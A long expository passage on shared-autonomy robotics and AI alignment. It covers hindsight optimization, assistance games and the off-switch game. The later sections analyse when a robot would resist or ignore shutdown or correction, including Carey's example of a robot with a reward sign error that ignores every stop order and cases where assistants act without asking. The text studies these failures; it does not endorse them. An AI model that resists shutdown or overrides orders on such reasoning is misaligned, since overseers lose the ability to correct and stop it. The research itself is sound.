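Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell's *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) kept Hauser's idea of planning for the whole distribution and allowed for other costs. It modelled the problem as a POMDP in which the robot observes the position of the hand, x, but not the goal, g, which stays the same throughout the task. At each step, the person gives an input u, and the robot updates its belief b(g) and then chooses a movement a.

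The update still uses Bayes' rule, with Ziebart's model supplying the probability of each input under each goal. The robot's own movements are not used in the calculation. Earlier predictors had often saved computing time by comparing only the hand's starting and current positions, which works when only the person moves it. If the robot is helping, this shortcut would count movement caused by the robot's own guess as evidence for that guess.

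Suppose the cup and the bowl are equally likely, and the robot moves the hand 2 centimetres towards the cup, which also takes it 1 centimetre further from the bowl. If each centimetre counts as one unit, the detour is 0 for the cup and 3 for the bowl. Inferring the goal from the hand's motion would raise the robot's belief in the cup from 0.5 to 0.95, although the person had done nothing. The robot would then move further towards the cup, and its belief would rise again. Using only the person's inputs prevents this loop.

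Next, the robot works out what each possible movement would cost under each goal. Let Q_g(x, u, a) be the cost of making movement a now, plus the lowest cost of finishing the task afterwards if g is the goal. The robot weights these costs by its belief,

Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, u, a), summed over all g,

and looks for the movement that makes the total smallest. In the experiments every moment away from the goal cost the same, until the hand came close and the cost began to fall. The robot also paid a penalty of (a − u)² for departing from the person's command, where u now stands for the movement the joystick input would produce by itself.

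For a small movement these two parts can be combined by hand. If V_g(x) is the lowest cost of reaching g from x, moving by a changes that cost by about a · ∇V_g(x). The robot therefore minimises

Σ b(g) a · ∇V_g(x) + (a − u)²,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

a = u − ½ Σ b(g) ∇V_g(x).

The robot adds a pull to the person's command, in the direction that lowers the expected cost. Far from the objects, the cost grows at a constant rate with distance, so each goal contributes a pull of fixed strength towards itself. The robot sums these pulls, weighting each by how likely it thinks that goal is.

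For example, the hand might be at (0, 0), with equally likely goals at (−1, 10) and (1, 10). The arrows of length one towards the goals are (−0.0995, 0.995) and (0.0995, 0.995), and their average is (0, 0.995). The robot therefore gives almost full help going forward, which is right for both goals, and none sideways. A blending robot that measured confidence by the difference between the two probabilities would give no help, because that difference is zero.

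If the goals are instead at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), on either side of the hand, the arrows are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and they cancel when both goals are equally likely. If a push to the left raises the belief in the left goal to 0.73, the average becomes (−0.46, 0), a little under half of full help. In this position the help grows steadily with confidence, much as it does in blending, but nobody has to choose a confidence threshold.

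Between these extremes, the help changes as the hand moves. If the hand starts at (0, 0) with both goals ahead, and the cost grows steadily with distance right up to the objects, the forward pull drops to 0.71 at (0, 9) and to zero at (0, 10). The hand then stays between the objects unless the person gives some sign of which one they want.

Real objects can be held in many ways, which complicates the problem. In one illustration, Javdani and colleagues gave a ball sixteen grasp positions. If the goal is the ball, any of them will do, so the robot uses the one that is easiest to reach when it calculates how to help. When it interprets the person's movements, it gives all sixteen some weight, because the person may be heading for a different one.

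### What hindsight optimization leaves out

Solving the POMDP exactly would mean comparing every plan under every belief the robot might hold. Javdani (2017), in *Acting under Uncertainty for Information Gathering and Shared Autonomy*, reports that solvers for such problems could take several seconds to choose one action. His own system chose an action fifty times a second using hindsight optimization, a shortcut that Fern and colleagues had tried in their door game. The shortcut assumes that the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards.

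In symbols, the best achievable cost for a robot with belief b is

V*(b) = min E[cost], over all ways the robot could act.

One way of acting has to serve for every goal until the evidence separates them. Hindsight optimization swaps the minimum and the average:

V_HS(b) = Σ b(g) V_g(x), summed over all g.

Here the robot plans optimally for each goal separately, as if it were about to learn which one was right. This can never raise the estimated future cost, so V_HS(b) ≤ V*(b).

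The drawback is that hindsight optimization gives the robot no reason to seek information. The robot in the earlier example scores +10 for bringing the right drink, −10 for the wrong one and 0 for nothing. Suppose it can also ask "tea or coffee?", which subtracts 1 from its score. Asking is then worth 9, but hindsight optimization values waiting at 10 because it assumes the robot will know the answer a moment later anyway. So the robot waits, and a moment later the same calculation leads it to wait again. If the person never volunteers the answer, the robot never brings a drink.

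Javdani and colleagues accepted this limitation for good reasons. A person using a joystick keeps giving the robot new evidence, so it rarely needs to seek more. The researchers also expected people to find constant questioning frustrating, and they did not want the robot to resist a user's command just to see how the user responded. Some goals, such as the exact spot on a table where a cup should go, are also hard to name. Hindsight optimization is therefore a sensible choice for steering an arm, but it would be much less suitable for an assistant that gets one short instruction and then works alone for an hour.

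The arm passes the first four tests of adoption. It also satisfies Russell's run-time condition, because it recalculates the average after every input. It only partly passes the fifth test. Uncertainty can make the robot hold back, as it does between two opposite goals, and the penalty keeps its movements close to the person's command, but uncertainty can never make the robot ask the person about their goal.

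### Grasping, eating and wrapping

The 2015 experiment compared the new method with blending. Ten people, all experienced in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each system. Both systems predicted the goal in the same way but differed in how they used the prediction. With the new method, the participants finished faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

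Participants reported feeling more in control with blending, and on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the new method, their average preference was 2.9. With so few participants, this preference was not statistically significant, but Javdani and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer the new method. One participant said they worked a little faster with the new method but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of it's own".

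Joystick recordings help explain the split. Participants who preferred the new method let the arm move by itself and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the new method's help, sometimes even when the arm was going to the right object, because it was taking a different route from theirs. In the recordings, one of these participants still reached the object sooner with the new method.

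The blending system gave no help from the starting position, so part of the gain in speed may come from the confidence measure the researchers chose. They took the measure from Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, which makes it a fair baseline, though perhaps not the best that blending could do.

A feeding task was better suited to showing the new method's value. Javdani and his colleagues recruited 23 people to spear bites of food from a plate with a fork held by the robot. The fork had to point the right way before it could spear anything, and turning it by joystick was tedious because it meant switching modes repeatedly.

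Every bite needed the fork turned the same way, so the fork's direction gave almost no clue to which bite the person wanted. The predict-then-act system was therefore little use while the fork was being turned. It helped for only 31 per cent of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence it needed. With hindsight optimization, the robot could turn the fork at once, and participants said this early help was the most useful. The whole task took 18.5 seconds on average.

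They also succeeded more often than with direct control (p = 0.021). Compared with blending, the difference in success was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050), while the difference in time was much clearer (p < 0.001). This time the participants preferred the faster method, ranking it above blending (p = 0.006) and liking it more (p = 0.012). Blending was not significantly faster than direct control.

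The team also tried a fully autonomous version, which one person said "made me feel inadequate". Eight people failed to spear a bite under full autonomy, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Nineteen failed at least once while steering the robot themselves, but only two commented on their own performance. Participants did not blame the algorithm for its mistakes when they shared control with the robot.

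In the third study, the person and the robot worked on separate parts of the same job. Four boxes stood in a row, each with a ribbon under it. The person tied the ribbons in any order while a two-armed robot stamped the boxes, and the two could not comfortably work on the same box at once. For each box the person might be heading for, the robot calculated the cost of reaching the nearest other box, and weighted that cost by the probability it assigned to the person's heading there. This let it start towards a box that the person probably did not want.

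The researchers compared this with a robot that stamped in a fixed order and one that waited until some box reached 50 per cent probability, then committed to a different box. The results below exclude two of the 28 participants, who did not follow directions.

| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's time | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time until both had finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |
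| Trials with a collision | 12 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

The study counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 centimetres of the person's. The robot using hindsight optimization had no collisions, because it kept watching and changed course. Participants also spent less time waiting for it than for the fixed-order robot, 0.46 seconds against 1.62. But it was the slowest of the three robots and took the longest to finish the job. People's own working times did not differ significantly.

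Participants did not rate it more highly either. They gave lower scores after a collision (p = 0.018), but after controlling for collisions, the analysis found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.733). Javdani thought people might like it more if the implementation were faster. That is plausible, though a robot that gives way whenever someone changes direction will usually lose some time.

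### Speed and control

Other researchers had already found that people do not always want the help that makes them fastest. When Kim and colleagues (2012) tested an assistive arm, participants with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control to the autonomous mode for tasks such as grasping objects. You and Hauser (2011) found the opposite in a difficult simulated task, where people preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest.

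Dragan and Srinivasa thought that task difficulty explained the disagreement. Autonomy had saved You and Hauser's users a lot of time, while Kim's users gave up control and still took about as long. The feeding and grasping results partly fit this explanation. Javdani added that the kind of work left to the user matters as well as the amount. In the grasping task, blending left people to move the hand, which was easy, and then turned it for them near the object. In the feeding task, it left them to turn the fork, which they disliked.

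Neither explanation accounts for differences between people doing the same task. One person who has lost the use of their arms may value steering the fork more than saving a few seconds, while another may find it a chore and gladly hand it over. Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, asked people with mobility impairments about feeding robots with different levels of autonomy and different risks of error. The participants did not prefer partial autonomy to low autonomy. Researchers who test assistive robots mainly on roboticists and judge the results by time may miss what the intended users want.

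Javdani's robot is uncertain about which object the person wants, but it uses a fixed assumption about how much the person minds being overruled. The designer sets this assumption through the size of the penalty for departing from the person's command. A robot that also treated the penalty as unknown could learn to hold back for one person and take over for another. Javdani and colleagues recognised the need to learn such preferences for each person, but their experiments used one setting for everybody.

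In his thesis, Javdani tried to relax a related assumption, that people act as though the robot were not helping. He let the robot learn how each person responded to help and take account of that before acting. Fifty-five people recruited online moved a simulated robot through mazes, where it could help by switching modes for them. On a measure proportional to the time they took, they averaged 35.7 without help, 18.8 with the ordinary method and 18.1 with the learned model. The number of times the person and robot switched modes at the same moment, undoing each other's work, fell by about two fifths.

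The extra gain in speed was small, though statistically significant. People still felt more in control with no help than with the improved version (p = 0.005). The method also had to simulate the person and the robot several steps ahead, which limited it to simple worlds like the mazes.

### Poor goals and missing goals

In the work described so far, the robot defers to the person about the goal and is uncertain only about what that goal is. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues (2017) considered a person who is making a poor choice. Suppose the robot's arm can lift one of two bottles much more reliably than the other, but the person doesn't know this and steers towards the wrong one. A robot that only infers the goal will help them reach that bottle, even though it is more likely to fail to lift it.

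Nikolaidis's robot keeps a belief about both what the person wants and how adaptable they are. It may start by moving towards the better bottle, and it continues if the person goes along with it. If the person keeps pushing the other way, the robot infers that they are unlikely to change their mind and gives in to keep their trust. In the team's experiment, people and robots performed better together this way than when the robot strictly followed the person's preference, and people still trusted the robot.

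This is useful when the person's choice is a simple mistake about the robot. But it brings back part of the standard model, because the designer has to specify what makes one bottle better. The person may want the awkward bottle because it contains their medicine. They will eventually get it if they persist, but a polite user who gives way after the first tug will get the wrong bottle and count as a success in the data.

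The problem is harder when the person's goal is not on the robot's list. The probabilities in a belief must add up to one across the listed goals, so the robot cannot represent "none of these". Suppose the list contains a cup on the left and a bowl on the right, and the person wants a spoon straight ahead. They push left five times and right five times to keep the hand centred. In the earlier model the pushes cancel, and the belief returns to 0.5 for each object. The robot looks merely undecided and keeps helping towards both. Carlson and Demiris's wheelchair did better in this respect because its confidence values did not have to add up to one, so it could withhold help from both doors.

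*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek and colleagues, 2021) gave robots a way to detect when a person's goal is missing from the set of known goals. For each known goal, the robot estimates β, the reliability of the person's choices in the noisily rational model. Suppose a cup is on the left, a bowl is on the right, and a push towards the wanted object is worth one more unit than a push away. If someone pushes left nine times out of ten, the best estimate of β for the cup is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they push five times each way, the best estimate is 0 for both the cup and the bowl, which means the pushes look random whichever of the two is the goal. People seldom push at random, so a low β for every known goal suggests that the right one is missing.

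The robot then hands back control, learns the new task by watching the person do it, and adds the task to its list. In a user study, the method did as well as ordinary shared autonomy when the person's goal was already on the list and better when it was not.

This still works only if movements towards the missing goal look different from movements towards the known ones. If the spoon lies beyond the cup on the left, as in the earlier example, nearly every push towards the spoon is also a push towards the cup. The estimate of β for the cup stays high, so the robot keeps helping the person pick up the cup until they steer past it.

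## Robotics and AI alignment arrive at a common model, 2016 to 2018

Javdani's robot arm used a model in which the person steers as though no robot were helping. But people who know that a machine is learning from them have a reason to behave differently. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee, for example, might explain each step and show it where the spare coffee is, even though simply making a cup would be faster.

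The coffee example comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. The paper treats the person and the robot as two players in one game, now usually called an assistance game.

### The assistance game

At the start, chance picks a state of the world, s, and an objective, θ, from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the person sees θ. At each step the person chooses an action a_H and the robot an action a_R, and each sees what the other did. Both then earn the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), although the robot cannot see how much it has earned. The best pair of strategies maximises

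E[Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)], summed over all time steps t,

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is unsuitable here, because a robot that learned a person's reward function by watching their morning routine and adopted it as its own would try to get coffee for itself. In the assistance game, the robot tries to get coffee for the person if the reward function defined by θ favours that. In one sense its objective is still fixed, because it always aims to maximise the person's reward, but it doesn't know what that reward is.

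Since the players share a reward, the person gains from making the robot better informed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with an example in which the person moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

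Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes people simply maximize the value of what they make themselves would infer that θ is below 0.5, take the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, their work is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that they value both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore reduces the value of the person's own work by 0.02 but increases the value of the robot's work by 4.1.

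The same arithmetic shows when teaching the robot is worthwhile. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ) in total, and one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

In a simulation, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid while the robot tried to learn which areas were valuable. An expert path went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest, while a teaching path visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions per condition, the robot did significantly better after teaching paths. No people took part, so the experiment didn't test whether real users would teach this way without being told to.

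### Turning two players into one

Games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve, and the best general algorithms take doubly exponential time. The assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information.

The proof replaces the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator tells the robot which action to take and gives the person a rule that assigns an action to each possible θ. The person applies the rule to their own θ, and the coordinator updates a belief about θ from the person's action. This is a POMDP with one decision-maker, and its hidden state is the pair (s, θ). A game with 100 world states and 5 possible objectives becomes a POMDP with 500 hidden states.

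The robot can therefore play optimally knowing only the current state and its belief about θ. But the coordinator has many options to choose from. If each player has four actions and θ has five possible values, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible rules for the person, and 4,096 combinations once the robot's action is included. The proof also assumes that the person and robot agree on their strategies in advance, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that nobody can program the person.

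Most of this was already familiar in robotics. Fern's hidden-goal model, which the 2016 paper cites as a special case of its own, and Javdani's robot arm both had a hidden goal, a belief and a POMDP. But in both models the person was part of the environment and produced evidence unintentionally. Suppose a cup lies ahead of the robot's hand and slightly to the left, and a bowl lies ahead and slightly to the right. Someone who ignores the robot pushes almost straight ahead for either object, so the robot learns little. Someone who wants the cup and knows the robot is learning can begin with a clear push to the left, accept a small detour, and let the robot do the rest. Alignment researchers made the person a second player with a reason to teach the robot.

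### Interpreting someone who is teaching

A robot should interpret people's actions differently if it expects them to be teaching it. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, took their approach from cognitive science. In that field's account, a pedagogic teacher chooses examples based on what the learner will conclude from them, and a pragmatic learner interprets the examples knowing this. People often do this in conversation. If someone says they ate some of the biscuits, the listener assumes they left a few.

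Their model keeps the noisily rational person but changes what the person values:

P(a_H | θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

Q now depends on b, the robot's belief, so an action can be valuable because it corrects that belief. This makes the calculation circular, because an action's value depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the interpretation depends on the action's value to people with different objectives. Fisac and colleagues looked for values that are consistent with each other, working backwards from the end of the task.

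In their cooking example, a person wants soup and the robot believes they want salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach. The person waits for one turn. A literal robot, which assumes that people act as if the robot already knew the recipe, fails to infer that the person wants soup. A pragmatic robot works out that anyone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so the person must want soup.

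With four recipes and a robot that began with no favourite, the computed chances of cooking the right meal were as follows.

| How reliably the person chooses | Literal robot, person acts as an expert | Pragmatic robot, person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

These are solutions to equations about simulated people who behave exactly as the robot expects, and the equations can have more than one consistent solution. If a person has a red button and a blue button, pressing red could mean "fetch the red object", but a person and robot who had agreed on the reverse would do just as well. Fisac and colleagues expected people to choose the obvious convention, though nothing in their model favors it.

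The method was also too slow for a robot to use while working. In 2026 Fisac and Elle Lazarski found a class of games for which it is fast. In their example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

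Suppose the person wants A, but the robot gives A a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted A would certainly do that, and someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so a literal robot raises its belief in A from 0.2 to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot still thinks B is more likely and puts its block on top. If the person had put the first block on top, the result would have been even worse for them, since that move fits only B. Whenever the robot's starting belief in A is below 1/3, the person can't get shape A, however rationally they behave. Lazarski and Fisac call this robot incorrigible, meaning here that nothing the person does will correct it.

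A pragmatic robot assumes the person knows how the literal robot interprets actions. Someone who wanted B would then put the first block on top, since that leaves no doubt, so the pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean A, and its belief in A goes to 1. Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy whenever every objective has its own signalling action and there is no penalty for signalling. The computation then takes about as long as planning for a known objective.

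Earlier critics had objected that pragmatic robots depend too heavily on people actually teaching. In the block example, a person who wants B but isn't teaching picks one of the two correct positions at random, so the pragmatic robot misreads B half the time. If there is a 0.2 chance that the person wants A, the pragmatic robot builds the right shape 60 per cent of the time, while the literal robot is right 80 per cent of the time by always building B. When the person does teach, the pragmatic robot is always right and the literal robot is still right 80 per cent of the time.

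Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot at least gives people a way to get what they want, because it responds more strongly to what they do. That is a good argument for a robot someone uses every day, since that person can learn that a side block means A, but a weaker one for a robot that meets strangers. The block-building results are again computed, with no human participants.

### Robots that act or ask in order to learn

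So far, the person has supplied the evidence and the robot has interpreted it. In an assistance game, the robot can also seek evidence, for instance by asking "tea or coffee?" Javdani's hindsight optimization gave the robot no reason to do this.

Roboticists were working on the same idea for cars. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), with Dragan among them, wrote *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* about an autonomous car that cannot tell whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention. Watching may not help, since attentive and distracted drivers look much alike on an empty road. So the car edges towards the other lane and sees what happens. Its planner adds a bonus for information to the usual reward for driving well:

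driving reward + λ × (entropy of the belief now − expected entropy afterwards).

Entropy measures uncertainty, and λ sets how much the car will give up to reduce it. Suppose the other driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, which is one bit of entropy. If an attentive driver slows down for the nudge with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2, the nudge removes about 0.4 bits on average. The car's estimate of the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 0.82 if they slow down and falls to 0.11 if they don't.

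In simulation and in a user study, the probing car estimated drivers' internal state significantly better than a car that only watched. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) cites this paper and applies the approach to groups of people.

The other driver hasn't agreed to be tested, and nudging towards a distracted driver is risky, so the driving reward has to limit that risk. The car's own objective is fixed, and its uncertainty is about another driver who is in its way. This matches the part of Russell's description in which a robot only has to stay out of people's way, but it isn't assistance, because the car isn't trying to get the other driver what they want.

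In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh and colleagues had a robot show a person two trajectories, such as two ways of overtaking, and ask which they preferred. People often can't demonstrate the driving they want or score it numerically, but they can usually compare two clips.

The hard part is choosing which two clips to show. Each trajectory has features, such as its speed and its distance from other cars, and the person's objective is a set of weights w on those features. After an answer, objectives that agree with it keep their full weight in the robot's belief, and the others lose weight exponentially, depending on how strongly they disagree. The robot computes how much total weight it would expect to remove if the person chose A, and how much if they chose B. It then picks the pair of trajectories for which the smaller of these two amounts is largest:

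max over pairs (A, B) of min(weight removed by answer A, weight removed by answer B).

Suppose four objectives are equally likely, the person answers reliably, and the robot can ask one of two questions, each offering a choice between A and B. On the first question, three objectives favour A, so the answer "A" rules out only one of the four. On the second, two favour A and two favour B, so either answer rules out two. The robot therefore asks the second question. In a simulated driving task, this method reached the right objective faster than methods that did not actively choose their questions.

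A question can split the robot's belief evenly and still be hard for the person to answer when the two clips look almost the same. Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, therefore chose questions by information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when giving it. If the robot rates both answers equally likely, the gain is one full bit when the person is sure of the answer and zero when the person would be guessing.

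These question-asking robots pass the fifth test of adoption more clearly than any shared autonomy system does, but they fail the third test if they ask all their questions before the task begins.

### The off-switch game

The fifth test also covers whether a robot will yield when someone tries to stop it. A robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason not to, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. It is more likely to achieve its objective if nobody can reach the switch.

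*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting while the person decides whether to press the off switch.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth

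0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

on average. A person who never makes mistakes lets the good action go ahead and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, although nobody programmed it to value being switched off. If it had replaced the two possible values with their average of 2, as the standard model allows, pressing the switch would tell it nothing and waiting could gain it nothing.

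Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that deferring is strictly the best option if the person chooses perfectly and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

People do make mistakes, of course. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

At e = 0.1, deferring is worth 5, still well above acting. At e = 0.4 it is worth 2, no better than acting. If the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, deferring beats acting by 10(1 − p − e). When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should therefore defer only while the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that learns its owner's wishes well will gradually lose its reason to defer. At p = 0.95, for example, the person has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time for deferring to be better.

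The calculation above makes mistakes equally likely whatever is at stake. For a noisily rational person, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring becomes

σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action when it is slightly better, and P(C) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's choices depend on how good the action is. The second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's choices are little evidence of whether it is right, so giving the toddler an off switch would be a bad idea.

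Designers can't solve the problem by making robots extremely unsure. In the paper's simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what it could really know. Adding more uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less helpful, and the loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Later analyses relaxed other assumptions and confirmed that uncertainty matters. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that this choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) showed that when people are boundedly rational, uncertainty is necessary for deference but does not guarantee it.

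### When deferring stops paying

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, removed that assumption. Russell was among them. In their example, an AI assistant has some code that will delete unwanted files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old kind or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

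| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

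The person is better off for this, so it isn't misbehaviour. But it means that an assistant can be helpful without being easy to stop, whereas in the original game the two went together. Garber and colleagues also proved that the obvious remedies, giving the person more information or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

Even with no such secrets, the robot has to value the information and update on it correctly. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions both assumptions. The proof that free information never hurts applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcome, and agents that follow them can prefer not to learn, because evidence might mislead them. Designers could avoid building such agents, but Neth replies that many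 people are sensitive to risk and may want their machines to be so too. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a realistic robot could not be certain of doing it.

To put numbers on his point about hearing, suppose an assistant is considering a hotel booking whose value to its owner, Alice, is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because it avoids the one case in ten where she would dislike the hotel. If the assistant mishears yes as no, or no as yes, with probability m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m, which is less than 40 once m exceeds about 1.2 per cent. So an assistant that is already fairly confident benefits from asking only if it very rarely mishears the answer.

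Both objections apply to robots with correct models, but a wrong model is probably the more common problem in practice. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell took up that problem with Smitha Milli in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017), which begins by arguing against complete obedience. If people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that infers those preferences from many orders can do better than one that carries out each order. For example, a self-driving car should give way when its owner takes the wheel because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident.

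Milli and colleagues then ran simulations in which the robot's model was wrong. A robot that considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a robot that followed every order. A robot that was missing features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than the fully obedient one. They concluded that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

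One of their results is that a full belief is not always safer than a point estimate. Some of their robots used only the objective that best explained the orders so far, which fails the second test of adoption. If such a robot misjudges how reliable the person is, it scales all its estimated preferences by the same factor, so its choice of action doesn't change. A robot with a full belief also weighs the evidence against its prior expectations, so the same misjudgement can change what it does.

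The simpler robot can also be used to detect missing features. If its model is right, it should follow a person's first order whenever that order would be best under some objective it can represent. Milli and colleagues therefore had it obey the first ten orders regardless and check how often it would have obeyed using its own estimate, based on one order at a time. Unless that was nearly always, the robot inferred that its model was missing something and kept obeying. This version performed better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and no worse when they weren't.

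*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argues that this protects against only some kinds of error. For instance, a robot that can't tell two different actions apart will seem to predict the person's orders perfectly while carrying out the wrong action. The paper's main example is a programming mistake. A risky plan is really worth 2 or −50, depending on an unknown preference, and a safe plan is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the risky plan's value as 2 or 54. Because both values are greater than 1, the faulty robot ignores every order to stop, even though it remains uncertain about the person's preference and updates its belief correctly.

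The proofs in *The Off-Switch Game* don't cover this robot, since they assume that its beliefs contain no such mistake. A defender could say the robot should consider more possibilities, including that the reward function itself is wrong. Carey answers that reasoning over everything that might matter is intractable, and that an off switch is meant for cases where the rest of the design has failed. In his example, hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order makes its average score positive again, as long as it can't find a route that avoids the button.

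If the reward for accepting shutdown is large enough, even a sound robot has a reason to switch itself off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, likewise requires that a machine neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown. Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works whatever the robot believes, and a robot with no incentive to remove it. He thought an assistance game could probably accommodate both. Factory robots have long had something like this module, an emergency stop button that cuts the power without relying on the software.

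## Learning objectives from physical corrections, 2013 to 2022

An emergency stop halts a robot, but a push can show it what to do instead. Someone who presses down on a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee probably wants the cup nearer the table for the rest of the trip. Robots built to work close to people have usually given way to such a push and then carried on as before.

### Yielding without learning

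The usual way to make a robot give way is impedance control, which Neville Hogan proposed in 1985. The robot plans a path in advance, and its controller behaves like a spring and a damper connecting the arm to the point on the path where it should be. If q is the arm's actual position and v its speed, and q_r and v_r are the planned values, the motors apply

u_r = K(q_r − q) + B(v_r − v),

where K is the stiffness of the spring and B the strength of the damper. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons moves the arm 10 centimetres off its path. When the person lets go, the spring pulls it back.

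This makes contact safer and lets the person feel where the arm is heading. But the robot planned its path from an objective, and if it always returns to that path, pushing it never changes the objective. A person who wants the cup carried lower has to hold the arm down all the way across the table.

Jain and colleagues (2013) let people change the robot's objective between attempts. The robot planned a path, the person improved part of it, and the robot used the difference to plan a better path next time. The person's path only had to be better than the robot's, not perfect. This robot infers what the person wants, but it fails the third test of adoption because the person cannot change its objective during an attempt.

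### Treating a push as evidence

In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Anca Dragan had the robot learn from physical corrections while it was still doing the task. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) combined that work with a 2018 sequel and set out the full derivation. It starts from the observation that people often push a robot because it is doing something wrong, which makes a push evidence about the right objective.

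They describe the task by a few features, each scored from 0 to 1, such as how close the cup is to the table and how upright it is. The person's objective is a set of weights θ on those features, and the reward at each moment is

r = θ · φ − λ‖u_h‖².

The first term multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. The second subtracts a penalty for the effort of the person's push, u_h, because people would rather not have to push. The designer chooses the features, but only the person knows the weights, θ.

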